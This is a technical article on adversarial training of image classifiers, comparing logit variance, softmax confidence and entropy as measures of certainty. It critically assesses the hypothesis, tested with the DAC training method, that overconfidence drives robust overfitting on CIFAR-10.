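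The approximation fails for confident predictions. With a variance of 9, as in A and B, it gives an entropy of −2.20, but entropy cannot be negative. When one logit is 5 higher than nine equal ones, it gives 1.18, while the true entropy is 0.34. Seguin and colleagues found few logit gaps above 5 in their adversarially trained networks but much larger gaps in their standard ones, where the approximation is even less accurate.

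Variance across dropout passes indicates uncertainty rather than certainty. Smith and Gal use a similar expansion to show that this variance, computed from the probabilities and summed over classes, is the leading term of the mutual information. In the earlier example of two confident passes that contradict each other, the summed variance is 0.48 and the mutual information is 0.64.

### Why entropy and confidence flatten out

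The reason entropy stops tracking logit variance is that it depends on a variance with different weights. Multiply all the logits by a number $\beta$, which is one divided by the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}$ weights each class by its probability at that $\beta$. Logit variance gives every class the same weight, $1/K$.

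At $\beta = 0$ the prediction is uniform and its entropy is $\ln K$. Adding up the changes from there to the original logits at $\beta = 1$ gives an exact formula:

$$H(p) = \ln K - \int_0^1 \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}(z)\,d\beta.$$

If the logits are small, the weights stay nearly equal up to $\beta = 1$, so the integral is about half the logit variance, which gives the approximation above. If the logits are large, one class may take almost all the probability well before $\beta$ reaches 1. The weighted variance then falls towards zero, and the entropy can barely decrease further. In case A, the weighted variance at $\beta = 1$ is 0.04, compared with a logit variance of 9.

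When one logit leads $K-1$ equal ones by a large amount $\ell$, the three measures are

$$1 - c \approx (K-1)e^{-\ell}, \qquad H \approx (K-1)e^{-\ell}(1+\ell), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{K-1}{K^2}\,\ell^2.$$

The entropy formula comes from *Relaxed-Responsibility Hierarchical Discrete VAEs* (2020). As the lead grows, confidence and entropy approach their limits exponentially fast, while the variance grows with the square of the lead. Entropy has a practical advantage over confidence when the lead is large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence in case C rounds to exactly one, but a careful calculation can still distinguish its entropy from zero.

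### The variance that a given confidence requires

A prediction with high confidence must have at least a certain logit variance. To see why, let $D$ be the top logit's average lead over the other $K-1$ logits. Rearranging the formula for softmax confidence gives

$$\sum_{j\neq\hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}}-z_j)} = \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

The exponential is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of these terms is at least $e^{-D}$. Their sum is then at least $(K-1)e^{-D}$, and therefore

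$$D \ge \ln\frac{(K-1)c}{1-c}.$$

For a given $D$, the variance is smallest when the other logits are all equal, and it is then $(K-1)D^2/K^2$. For any confidence above $1/K$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) \ge \frac{K-1}{K^2}\left[\ln\frac{(K-1)c}{1-c}\right]^2.$$

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.90 requires a logit variance of at least 1.74. In cases A, C and E, the rival classes have equal logits, so each case has the minimum variance for its confidence.

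The bound also means that a low average variance, such as a low value of Zhang and colleagues' adversarial certainty, limits how common high confidence can be. If the average variance over a set of images is 0.87, at most about half of them can have a variance of 1.74 or more, so at most about half can have a confidence of 0.90 or more.

Logit variance can be high when confidence is low. Reversing the sign of every logit leaves the variance unchanged, so nine logits of 0 and one of −10 have the same variance as case A. But the confidence is only 0.11, and the entropy is 2.20, close to the maximum of 2.30. All of the variance comes from one class that the model considers very unlikely. High adversarial certainty alone is therefore weak evidence that a model makes confident predictions, and the confidence or the logit gap is needed as well.

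### Entropy at a given confidence

The entropy also has limits once the confidence is known:

$$-\ln c \;\le\; H(p) \;\le\; -c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c) + (1-c)\ln(K-1).$$

The lower limit holds because no class has a probability above $c$, so every $-\ln p_k$ in the weighted average is at least $-\ln c$. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, treat $-\ln c$ as one member of a family of entropies that also includes ordinary entropy. The upper limit comes from Fano's inequality, and a prediction reaches it when all classes except the most probable one have equal probabilities. For ten classes and a confidence of 0.50, the limits are 0.69 and 1.79. Case D lies almost exactly at the lower limit and case E at the upper limit.

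The lower limit on entropy is looser for averages over many images than for a single prediction. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives a bound due to Kovalevskij, under which the average entropy is at least $2\ln 2\,(1-\bar{c})$ when the average confidence $\bar{c}$ is between 0.5 and 1. For example, if one prediction is certain and another is split evenly between two classes, their average confidence is 0.75 and their average entropy is 0.35. A single prediction with confidence 0.75 has an entropy of at least 0.56, so average confidence and average entropy need not describe any prediction the model makes.

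### Changing the number of classes

Because of the variance bound, researchers should not compare logit variances between datasets with different numbers of classes. Each prediction in the table has a confidence of 0.90, with the remaining probability split equally among the other classes.

| Number of classes | Lead of the top logit | Logit variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
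| 10 | 4.39 | 1.74 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 6.79 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 9.10 | 0.083 | 1.02 |

With more classes, the top logit needs a larger lead over the others to reach the same confidence. But the variance is an average over classes, and when there are many classes, almost all of their logits lie close to the mean. The minimum variance needed for 90% confidence peaks at 2.05 with five classes and falls after that. A model with an adversarial certainty of 0.5 could therefore be 90% confident on every CIFAR-100 image but not on every CIFAR-10 image.

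The same logarithm appears in work on face recognition, where the number of classes can be very large. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, fix the length of the network's feature vectors and ask how long they must be for a given probability. Their lower limit is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\ln\frac{(K-1)c}{1-c},$$

which rises from 3.96 for 10 classes to 6.72 for 100 at a probability of 0.90. The required length grows with the number of classes, while the required variance falls by almost three quarters.

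Confidence also depends on the number of classes, $K$, even when the logits stay in the same range. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all logits stay within fixed limits, every softmax probability shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ as $K$ grows. They study attention, where $K$ is the number of items in the input, but the proof holds for any softmax. With one logit of 10 and the rest 0, the confidence falls from 0.9996 for ten classes to 0.957 for 1,000, and the logit variance falls from 9 to 0.10.

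### Changing the temperature

Raising the temperature lowers a prediction's confidence and raises its entropy, unless all the logits are equal. Mattei and Loureiro derive this from the stronger result that the probabilities become more evenly spread by almost any reasonable measure. A temperature of $T$ also divides the logit variance by $T^2$.

Applying the same temperature to every image doesn't change their predicted classes, but it can change which images look most certain, as in cases D and E.

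| Temperature | D: confidence, entropy, variance | E: confidence, entropy, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.69, 64 | 0.90, 0.54, 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.70, 16 | 0.50, 1.79, 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.85, 4 | 0.25, 2.21, 0.11 |

At a temperature of 0.5, E is a more certain prediction than D by both confidence and entropy, but at a temperature of 2, D is more certain by both measures. D's confidence can never exceed 0.50 because its two largest logits are equal and remain equal at any temperature. The ratio of the two predictions' logit variances is about 37 at every temperature.

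The variance ranking is also unchanged by any linear adjustment of the logits that preserves every possible prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that such an adjustment must multiply all the logits by one positive number and shift them all by the same amount. The shift may differ between images but does not affect the variance, so the adjustment multiplies every image's logit variance by the same factor.

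For adversarial certainty, this holds only if the adversarial images stay the same. A different temperature changes the gradients that PGD follows, so an attack on the rescaled model can produce different images with different logits.

Ordinary training also changes the scale of the logits, by different amounts for different images. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that the logit vector kept getting longer as a network trained on CIFAR-10, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which it had not been trained to classify. The squared length equals $K(\mathrm{Var}(z) + \bar{z}^2)$, so it depends on the mean logit as well as the variance.

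They then computed the training loss from logits rescaled to a constant length. This amounts to using a separate temperature for each image, and it removes differences in logit scale between images that a single temperature would leave. Training this way made confidence a much better measure for detecting unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network wrongly accepted 15.7% of images from six other collections, down from 49.5%.

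### How strongly each measure responds to the logits

Researchers who want a model to be less certain can train it to lower its confidence or variance, or to raise its entropy. The training signal depends on the gradient, which is how much the measure changes when one logit changes slightly. For logit $i$, the three gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{2}{K}(z_i-\bar{z}), \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial z_i} = c\,(\mathbb{1}[i=\hat{y}] - p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i(-\ln p_i - H).$$

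The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=\hat{y}]$ is one for the predicted class and zero for the others. The first formula follows from the definition of variance. The second is the standard derivative of a softmax probability and requires a single top class; *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) also uses it. The third comes from *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017). The table gives the gradients for the top logit when the other nine logits are equal.

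| Lead | Logit variance | Softmax confidence | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 (case E) | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| 10 (case A) | 1.8 | 0.0004 | −0.004 |
| 20 (case C) | 3.6 | 0.00000002 | −0.0000004 |

The gradient of the variance grows with the lead, so it is largest for the most confident predictions, where the gradients of confidence and entropy almost vanish. Giving confidence and entropy more weight in training would not solve this. Multiplying the confidence gradient by about 4,400 would make it equal to the variance gradient in case A, but would raise it to about 1,100 in case E, where the variance gradient is 0.40.

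A vanishing gradient matters less if the measure is part of the training loss, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes too. Pereyra and colleagues subtract the entropy, multiplied by a weight $w$, from the cross-entropy loss. If the top class is correct and the others are equal, the gradient of this combined loss for the top logit is

$$(1-c)(w\,\ell\,c - 1).$$

The gradient of the total loss with respect to the lead is zero when $\ell c = 1/w$. Pereyra and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which gives a lead of about 10, as in case A. The penalty therefore stops the logits from growing without limit, even though its own gradient is tiny at that lead. Adding the confidence to the loss with a weight of 1 or less would not stop this growth, because the loss would always fall as the lead increased.

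Zhang and colleagues instead lower the chosen measure in a separate step before reducing the loss. A vanishing gradient would make that step ineffective, which may help explain why variance worked best in their comparison. This explanation is plausible for very confident predictions, but much less so for leads of 5 or below, where the gradients of the other two measures are still substantial.

Variance also has a large gradient for some predictions that are not confident. In case B, its gradient is 0.6 for each of the five top logits and −0.6 for each of the others, while the entropy gradients are about −0.003 and 0.003. Lowering the variance would bring the logits of the five unlikely classes closer to those of the five tied ones, even though no class has a probability above 0.20. This could remove useful information about which classes an image resembles.

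The final table gives the effect of one change at a time on each measure.

| Change | Softmax confidence | Predictive entropy | Logit variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top logit's lead over nine equal rivals grows from 10 to 20 | Rises by 0.0004 | Falls by 0.0045 | Rises from 9 to 36 |
| Probability shared equally by the rivals moves to one of them | No change | Falls | Rises |
| One of ten equal logits falls by 10 | Rises from 0.10 to 0.11 | Falls from 2.30 to 2.20 | Rises from 0 to 9 |
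| In case A, one of the nine lower logits falls from 0 to −10 | Rises by 0.00005 | Falls by 0.0005 | Rises from 9 to 20 |
| The true class and a wrong class exchange logits | No change | No change | No change |
| The temperature doubles in case E | Falls from 0.50 to 0.25 | Rises from 1.79 to 2.21 | Falls from 0.43 to 0.11 |

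## Whether overconfidence lowers robustness to new adversarial examples

Late in adversarial training, a network becomes less robust on test images while it keeps improving on its training images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is a cause. They hypothesise that a network will be more robust on test images if training lowers its adversarial certainty, the average logit variance on the adversarial examples it trains on.

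They support this with a comparison of the best and last models, an experiment that lowers certainty directly, and a theorem about a simple classifier. All three have the same weakness, which is that certainty on training examples is hard to separate from accuracy on them.

### Comparing the best and last models

Zhang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 training and test images with ten steps of PGD, once against the best model and once against the last. They drew the predicted labels as heatmaps with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The cell in row $j$ and column $k$ is

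$$h_{j,k} = \frac{\text{images of class } j \text{ that the model labels } k \text{ under attack}}{\text{images of class } j}.$$

Cells on the diagonal hold the correct predictions. On training images, the last model's predictions fall mostly on the diagonal, while the best model's are more spread out. The best model's training and test heatmaps are much more alike than the last model's.

To summarise each row in one number, Zhang and colleagues use label-level variance:

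$$V_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_{j,k} - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}.$$

The $1/K$ inside the brackets is the row's mean, because the row's shares add up to one. The measure is called a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. It was higher for the last model than for the best model, which they took to mean that the last model was more certain.

But the diagonal cell $h_{j,j}$ is simply the robust accuracy on class $j$. If the wrong predictions are spread equally over the other classes, label-level variance depends on nothing else:

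$$V_j = \frac{|h_{j,j} - 1/K|}{\sqrt{K-1}}.$$

The table gives some possible rows for attacked pictures of cats, with ten classes.

| Predicted labels | Robust accuracy on cats | Label-level variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% cat, the rest spread equally | 50% | 0.13 |
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 50% | 0.20 |
| 90% cat, the rest spread equally | 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% cat | 100% | 0.30 |
| 100% dog | 0% | 0.30 |

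In a heatmap, robust overfitting appears as a stronger diagonal on training images for the last model and a larger difference between training and test. The heatmaps therefore mostly show the overfitting that overconfidence is supposed to explain, and give little evidence that overconfidence causes it.

Label-level variance also doesn't measure confidence. It would be the highest possible for a network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.11 on every attacked cat and gave every other class slightly less than 0.10.

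Adversarial certainty is better evidence because it is computed from the logits. Zhang and colleagues measured it for each true class and again found higher values for the last model. They expected this because the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. That reasoning is incomplete, since logits of any size can produce the same labels. The measurement is still valid, though, and it is consistent with Seguin and colleagues' finding that logits on training images grow late in training.

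Still, a network must become more certain about its training examples to fit them closely. If the loss on an attacked image falls from 1 to 0.1, the probability of the true class rises from 0.37 to 0.90. With ten classes, the smallest possible logit variance, given by the bound in the previous section, then rises from 0.25 to 1.78. The last model's higher certainty may therefore be a by-product of its lower training loss.

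The extra correct predictions seem to come mainly from difficult images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and to drop rapidly on test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. The researchers conclude that the network memorises the hard images. Removing hard images after epoch 100 improved test accuracy, and more so in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

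Zhang and colleagues argue instead that a model trained only on adversarial examples it classifies with certainty will do badly on test examples it classifies with less certainty. However, certainty depends on the model as well as the image. The model may be less certain about test examples because it has not fitted them, in which case the mismatch in certainty is a result of overfitting.

It is also unclear how examples that a model already classifies confidently could do much harm. When the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.01, so such examples barely affect the weights. This could explain why robustness stops improving, but not why it declines.

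### Lowering certainty directly

Changing a model's certainty and measuring the effect is a stronger test than comparing two models. Zhang and colleagues did this with a training method that moves the weights a step in the direction that lowers adversarial certainty before each ordinary adversarial training update. They trained the last model this way for one more epoch, once for each of several step sizes from 0.1 to 2.0.

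Adversarial certainty on the training images kept falling as the step size increased. Test robust accuracy rose up to a step size of about 1.3 and then fell. In a second version, a step of 0.7 was divided into up to ten smaller ones. The gain in robust accuracy again grew at first and then shrank as certainty decreased. Starting from the best model instead produced smaller gains, and robust accuracy had not declined even at a step size of 2.0.

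So lower certainty is not always better. Zhang and colleagues say that it helps within a "feasible region" around the current weights, and that this region is larger for the best model than for the last model. But they define the region only implicitly. If we can tell that a model has left it only because robustness has stopped improving, then no result could disprove the claim that lower certainty helps inside it. The fall in robustness beyond 1.3 might instead mean that certainty has an optimal level, or that large steps damage the network in other ways.

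The difference between the two starting points is also easy to explain, because the last model had lost almost eight percentage points of robust accuracy since its peak and so had more to regain than the best model.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the extra epoch alone produced the gains. Zhang and colleagues saved a model every 20 epochs during ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART, then trained each saved model for one more epoch with and without the certainty step. The step lowered certainty and improved test robust accuracy across the saved models. They did not compare it with steps of the same length in other directions, such as a random one, so it is unclear whether the lower certainty improved robustness or whether other disturbances to an overfitted network would work too.

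Lower certainty is not enough to make a network more robust to new adversarial examples, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers certainty without changing any predicted label. Any real gain in robustness must therefore come from a change in what the network learns.

Lower certainty may restore the influence of examples the network has already fitted. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99 and nine other classes share the rest equally. Halving the logits lowers the logit variance from 4.15 to 1.04 and the true class's probability to 0.77. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit goes from −0.01 to −0.23, which is about 23 times as large in magnitude. The next update then depends less on the hard images the network has not yet fitted. If this is how the method works, its success is compatible with Lee and colleagues' account, in which memorising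 hard images causes the decline.

*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* notes a suspicion that methods that shrink the logits merely hide gradients. This is less of a worry for Zhang and colleagues' fully trained models, because they also improved under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

### Two methods that lower certainty as a side effect

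Zhang and colleagues also measured adversarial certainty in models trained with two methods that other researchers had designed for different purposes. Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as the images, so that training finds weights where small changes do not sharply increase the loss. Consistency regularisation uses data augmentation to make randomly altered copies of each image, and encourages the network to respond similarly to attacks on those copies.

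Both methods improved robust accuracy, and both lowered adversarial certainty in the best and last models. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising and take it as evidence for their hypothesis.

Certainty may partly measure how closely a network has fitted its training examples, which would make the result less surprising. Any method that reduces robust overfitting by limiting this fit should also reduce certainty, whether or not certainty itself affects robustness. Testing whether it does would require comparing models with the same robust accuracy on the training set but different certainty.

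Explicitly lowering certainty on top of either method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say the gains were mostly small because both methods had already reduced certainty. The methods had also removed most of the robust overfitting, so there was less left to correct.

### What Theorem 1 proves

The theoretical support comes from an artificial problem with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one robust feature, which the attacker cannot change. It equals $y$ with probability $p > 1/2$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each example also has $d$ non-robust features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single non-robust feature predicts the class only weakly, but combining all $d$ of them can predict it well.

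The classifier is linear, with a single adjustable weight $w > 0$:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right).$$

A larger $w$ makes it rely more on the robust feature $x_1$. The attack shifts the mean of every non-robust feature by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, from $\eta y$ to $(\eta - \varepsilon)y$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, robust accuracy is

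$$R = p\,\Phi\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)+w}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)-w}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Theorem 1 is about one gradient update of $w$ on examples attacked with shift $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ lies between $\eta - w/d$ and $\eta$. A larger $\varepsilon$ in this range gives lower adversarial certainty before the update and higher robust accuracy after it, against a test attack with a shift between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that less certain training examples improve robustness.

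The proof shows that as $\varepsilon$ grows, certainty falls and the updated weight rises, and that test robust accuracy rises with the updated weight. The example in the table compares the two ends of the permitted range for $\varepsilon$. It uses 100 non-robust features with $\eta = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$, a starting weight of 5, a learning rate of 100 and a test shift of 0.15.

| | Training shift 0.05 | Training shift 0.10 |
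|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on training attack, before update | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Adversarial certainty" in the proof | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| Weight after update | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Robust accuracy on test attack, after update | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The stronger training attack makes the non-robust features less useful, so the update moves the classifier further towards the robust classifier. This result is sensible, but whether it is about certainty depends on how the proof defines certainty.

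The definition starts from the four combinations of true and predicted label. Two are correct and have probability $R/2$ each, and two are wrong and have probability $(1-R)/2$ each. The proof averages the squares of these four probabilities:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{R^2 + (1-R)^2}{8} = \frac{2R^2 - 2R + 1}{8}.$$

A variance would require subtracting the mean probability, 1/4, before squaring. Leaving this out adds a constant 1/16, which doesn't affect the theorem. For two classes with the same robust accuracy, label-level variance is $V = |R - 1/2|$, so one can rewrite the proof's certainty as

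$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{V^2}{4} + \frac{1}{16}.$$

The theorem therefore concerns the spread of predicted labels, the same quantity as the heatmaps, and not the spread of the logits.

Over the theorem's range of $\varepsilon$, $R$ is above one half, where the proof's certainty is just an increasing function of robust accuracy. "Less certain" examples are therefore those that the classifier gets wrong more often. As $R$ rises, the share of the more common predicted label within each true class also rises, and the entropy of the predicted labels falls. The theorem would still hold if either of these measures replaced the proof's certainty, so it is no reason to prefer variance to confidence or entropy, let alone variance computed from logits.

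The theorem also varies the attack and keeps the model fixed, whereas the heatmaps compare two models under the same type of attack and the step-size experiment changes the model's weights. A result about stronger training attacks does not show that making a model less certain under the same attack would make it more robust.

Robust overfitting cannot occur in this problem because the update uses the whole distribution of attacked examples instead of a limited training set that could be memorised. Training and test differ only in the strength of the attack.

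An appendix extends the theorem to an attacker who can shift every feature, including the robust one, by up to $\varepsilon$. The extended theorem requires a larger starting weight, above 13.5 in the example, and has the same limitations because it uses the same definition of certainty.

### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Several other accounts attribute the same decline to causes other than the model's own certainty, and two of them attribute it to the training labels. Adversarial training gives an attacked image the original's label with full certainty, even though the attack may have made the image ambiguous. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as label noise, which a network can memorise. *Soften to Defend* (2024) links robust overfitting to memorising overconfident labels, and replaces them with softer ones based on the network's predictions.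 Both accounts are close to Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, but they attribute the network's overconfidence to its training labels.

Other accounts concern what the network learns. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), cutting the learning rate lets the network memorise non-robust features of the training images. These features do not generalise, and an attacker can exploit them on new images.

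Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But on a picture of a car, they also raise the logit for "truck", and training with a fully certain label penalises this. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features found only on cars.

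To test this, they measured how much each feature contributes to the logit of the true class, then compared the contributions between classes. An 18-layer network used shared features most around epoch 108, when its robust test accuracy peaked, and much less by the end of training. When the network also learned from a teacher's softer labels, its best and last models differed little.

Under this account, the last model should have high adversarial certainty, because suppressing the logits of related classes tends to spread the scores apart. But the harm comes from losing information about which classes an image resembles. This agrees with the experiment in which Seguin and colleagues shuffled a teacher's lower logits.

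The training objective may also matter. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class over the true one, while the network still minimises an ordinary loss. The paper reports that this eliminates robust overfitting, though elsewhere it claims only mitigation. This would suggest that robust overfitting comes partly from using the same loss for the attacker and the network.

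### Confidence on images the network cannot learn

The closest recent test of the overconfidence hypothesis comes from adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, argue that robustness depends on confidence for a particular group of images.

Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 networks of an 18-layer design misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899. Lee and Chung call the first group robustly unlearnable. Which images are in this group depends on the network, and a wide 34-layer design had only 1,559 of them.

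They then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew, both under ordinary adversarial training and in students of a teacher that was confident about these images. When the teacher was uncertain about them, its students' robust accuracy on the test set stayed stable.

Lee and Chung also used five distillation methods to compare a low-entropy teacher (average entropy of 0.059 nats on unlearnable images) with a high-entropy teacher (1.882 nats). The table gives the students' results, averaged over the five methods.

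| | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Training minus test robust accuracy | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Fall in test robust accuracy from its peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The differences are very large, but the two teachers have different designs and training, so entropy may not be the only cause. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* avoids this problem by using a single teacher and gradually mixing the true labels into its outputs. The students' adversarial variance, which the paper links to robust overfitting, rose with the weight given to the true labels. Mixing in true labels changes more than confidence because it also corrects the teacher's mistakes, but one would expect those corrections to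 help the student.

Lee and Chung's theory explains why confident targets could be harmful. They analyse a two-layer network that cannot represent the feature needed for the unlearnable images. It first learns the other images, whose influence on the weights then fades. If the targets for the unlearnable images are confident, the network can match them only by memorising random noise in those images, and an attacker can use this noise to fool it on new images. If the targets are uncertain, training does not keep pushing the network to memorise the noise. Without unlearnable images, ordinary adversarial training in this model generalises well. Unlike Theorem 1, the analysis uses a finite training set, so overfitting can occur.

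This supports a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis. In Lee and Chung's theory, even the good teacher is highly confident about learnable images, and this does no harm. The harm comes from training the student to be confident about images whose true class it cannot robustly recognise. However, their experiments vary the confidence of the targets and do not measure the student's logit variance.

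Adversarial certainty cannot distinguish these cases because it averages over all images. Suppose a tenth of the training images are unlearnable. One network has a logit variance of 2 on every attacked image, while another has 2.2 on the learnable images and 0.2 on the unlearnable ones. Both have an adversarial certainty of 2, but only the first is confident on the unlearnable images, where Lee and Chung's theory predicts harm.

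## The three measures compared as training targets

Zhang and colleagues' training method, Decrease Adversarial Certainty (DAC), adds a step to adversarial training that lowers logit variance on the adversarial examples. They also tried softmax confidence and predictive entropy in place of variance. Variance did best, but they give few details of the other two versions.

### How DAC works

Ordinary adversarial training attacks a batch of images, then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images. DAC attacks each batch twice and updates the weights twice.

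1. Run PGD against the current weights to make adversarial examples.
2. Compute the average logit variance on these examples, and move the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it fastest.
3. Run PGD again on the same original images, this time against the moved weights.
4. Starting from the moved weights, take the usual training step to lower the loss on the new examples.

In symbols, $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before the batch and $\theta_{t+0.5}$ for the weights after the second step. With $\mathrm{AC}$ for adversarial certainty and $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the loss on adversarial examples, the two updates are

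$$\theta_{t+0.5} = \theta_t - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t+0.5} - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5}).$$

The step size $\lambda$ controls how strongly DAC lowers certainty, and $\gamma$ is the ordinary learning rate. The first update ignores the true labels, so it reduces the spread of the logits for right and wrong predictions alike. The second update uses the labels and usually pushes the logit of the true class back up.

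Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\left[\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5}) + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)\right].$$

If both gradients came from the same weights, this would be ordinary training with the loss $L_{\mathrm{rob}} + (\lambda/\gamma)\,\mathrm{AC}$. So DAC is close to adding a penalty on logit variance to $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$, except that it computes $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ after the weights have moved, on adversarial examples made for the new weights.

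The penalty may also become stronger during training, because its weight depends on $\lambda/\gamma$ and the learning rate $\gamma$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, certainty has 100 times as much weight at the end as at the beginning. The increase begins at epoch 100, around when robust overfitting sets in. The paper does not give the value of $\lambda$ for its main experiments.

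### Results with logit variance

Zhang and colleagues tested DAC on PreActResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34. They trained each network for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The training attack was ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. They added DAC to ordinary adversarial training and to two variants, TRADES and MART.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent.

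| Network and training method | Last model, without DAC | Last model, with DAC | Best model, without DAC | Best model, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 39.66 | 42.78 | 45.71 | 48.20 |
| PreActResNet-18, TRADES | 44.99 | 46.40 | 48.06 | 48.96 |
| PreActResNet-18, MART | 44.68 | 47.24 | 46.01 | 47.69 |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary | 45.84 | 49.75 | 51.94 | 53.33 |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 47.74 | 51.80 | 52.63 | 53.99 |
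| WideResNet-34, MART | 44.89 | 47.65 | 50.31 | 51.48 |

DAC improved all 12 results. The paper also tests it on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Across the three datasets, DAC improved the result in all 28 comparisons under AutoAttack with this perturbation limit, by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. It also helped on all three datasets when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the whole change instead of the change to each colour value. That test used only the smaller network and 20 steps of PGD, and the gains ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 points.

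DAC does not replace early stopping. In five of the six rows, the best model without DAC is more robust than the last model with it. For the smaller network under ordinary adversarial training, the gap in robustness between the best and last models shrinks only from 6.05 points to 5.42. Most of DAC's benefit there comes from making both models more robust. The gap shrinks more for WideResNet-34, from 6.10 points to 3.58.

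DAC had a mixed effect on accuracy for unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although the paper states that it improves accuracy in every setting. On the smaller network with ordinary adversarial training, the last model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.6%. But on WideResNet-34, the best model's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.1% with ordinary adversarial training, and from 83.3% to 80.1% with MART.

Some of the gains also depend heavily on the attack. The most extreme case is WideResNet-34 on house numbers, where DAC raised the best model's robust accuracy from 53.4% to 68.0% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 49.5% to 50.4% under AutoAttack. DAC seems to have made that network much harder for PGD to attack without making it much more robust.

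This happened to a lesser extent on CIFAR-10. For PreActResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, DAC improved the last model by 4.0 points and the best model by 3.0 under PGD, and by 3.1 and 2.5 respectively under AutoAttack. Roughly four fifths of the improvement therefore remained under the stronger attack. The house-number result is still a reason to be careful with comparisons that use only PGD, including the comparison of the three measures.

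### Variance, confidence and entropy

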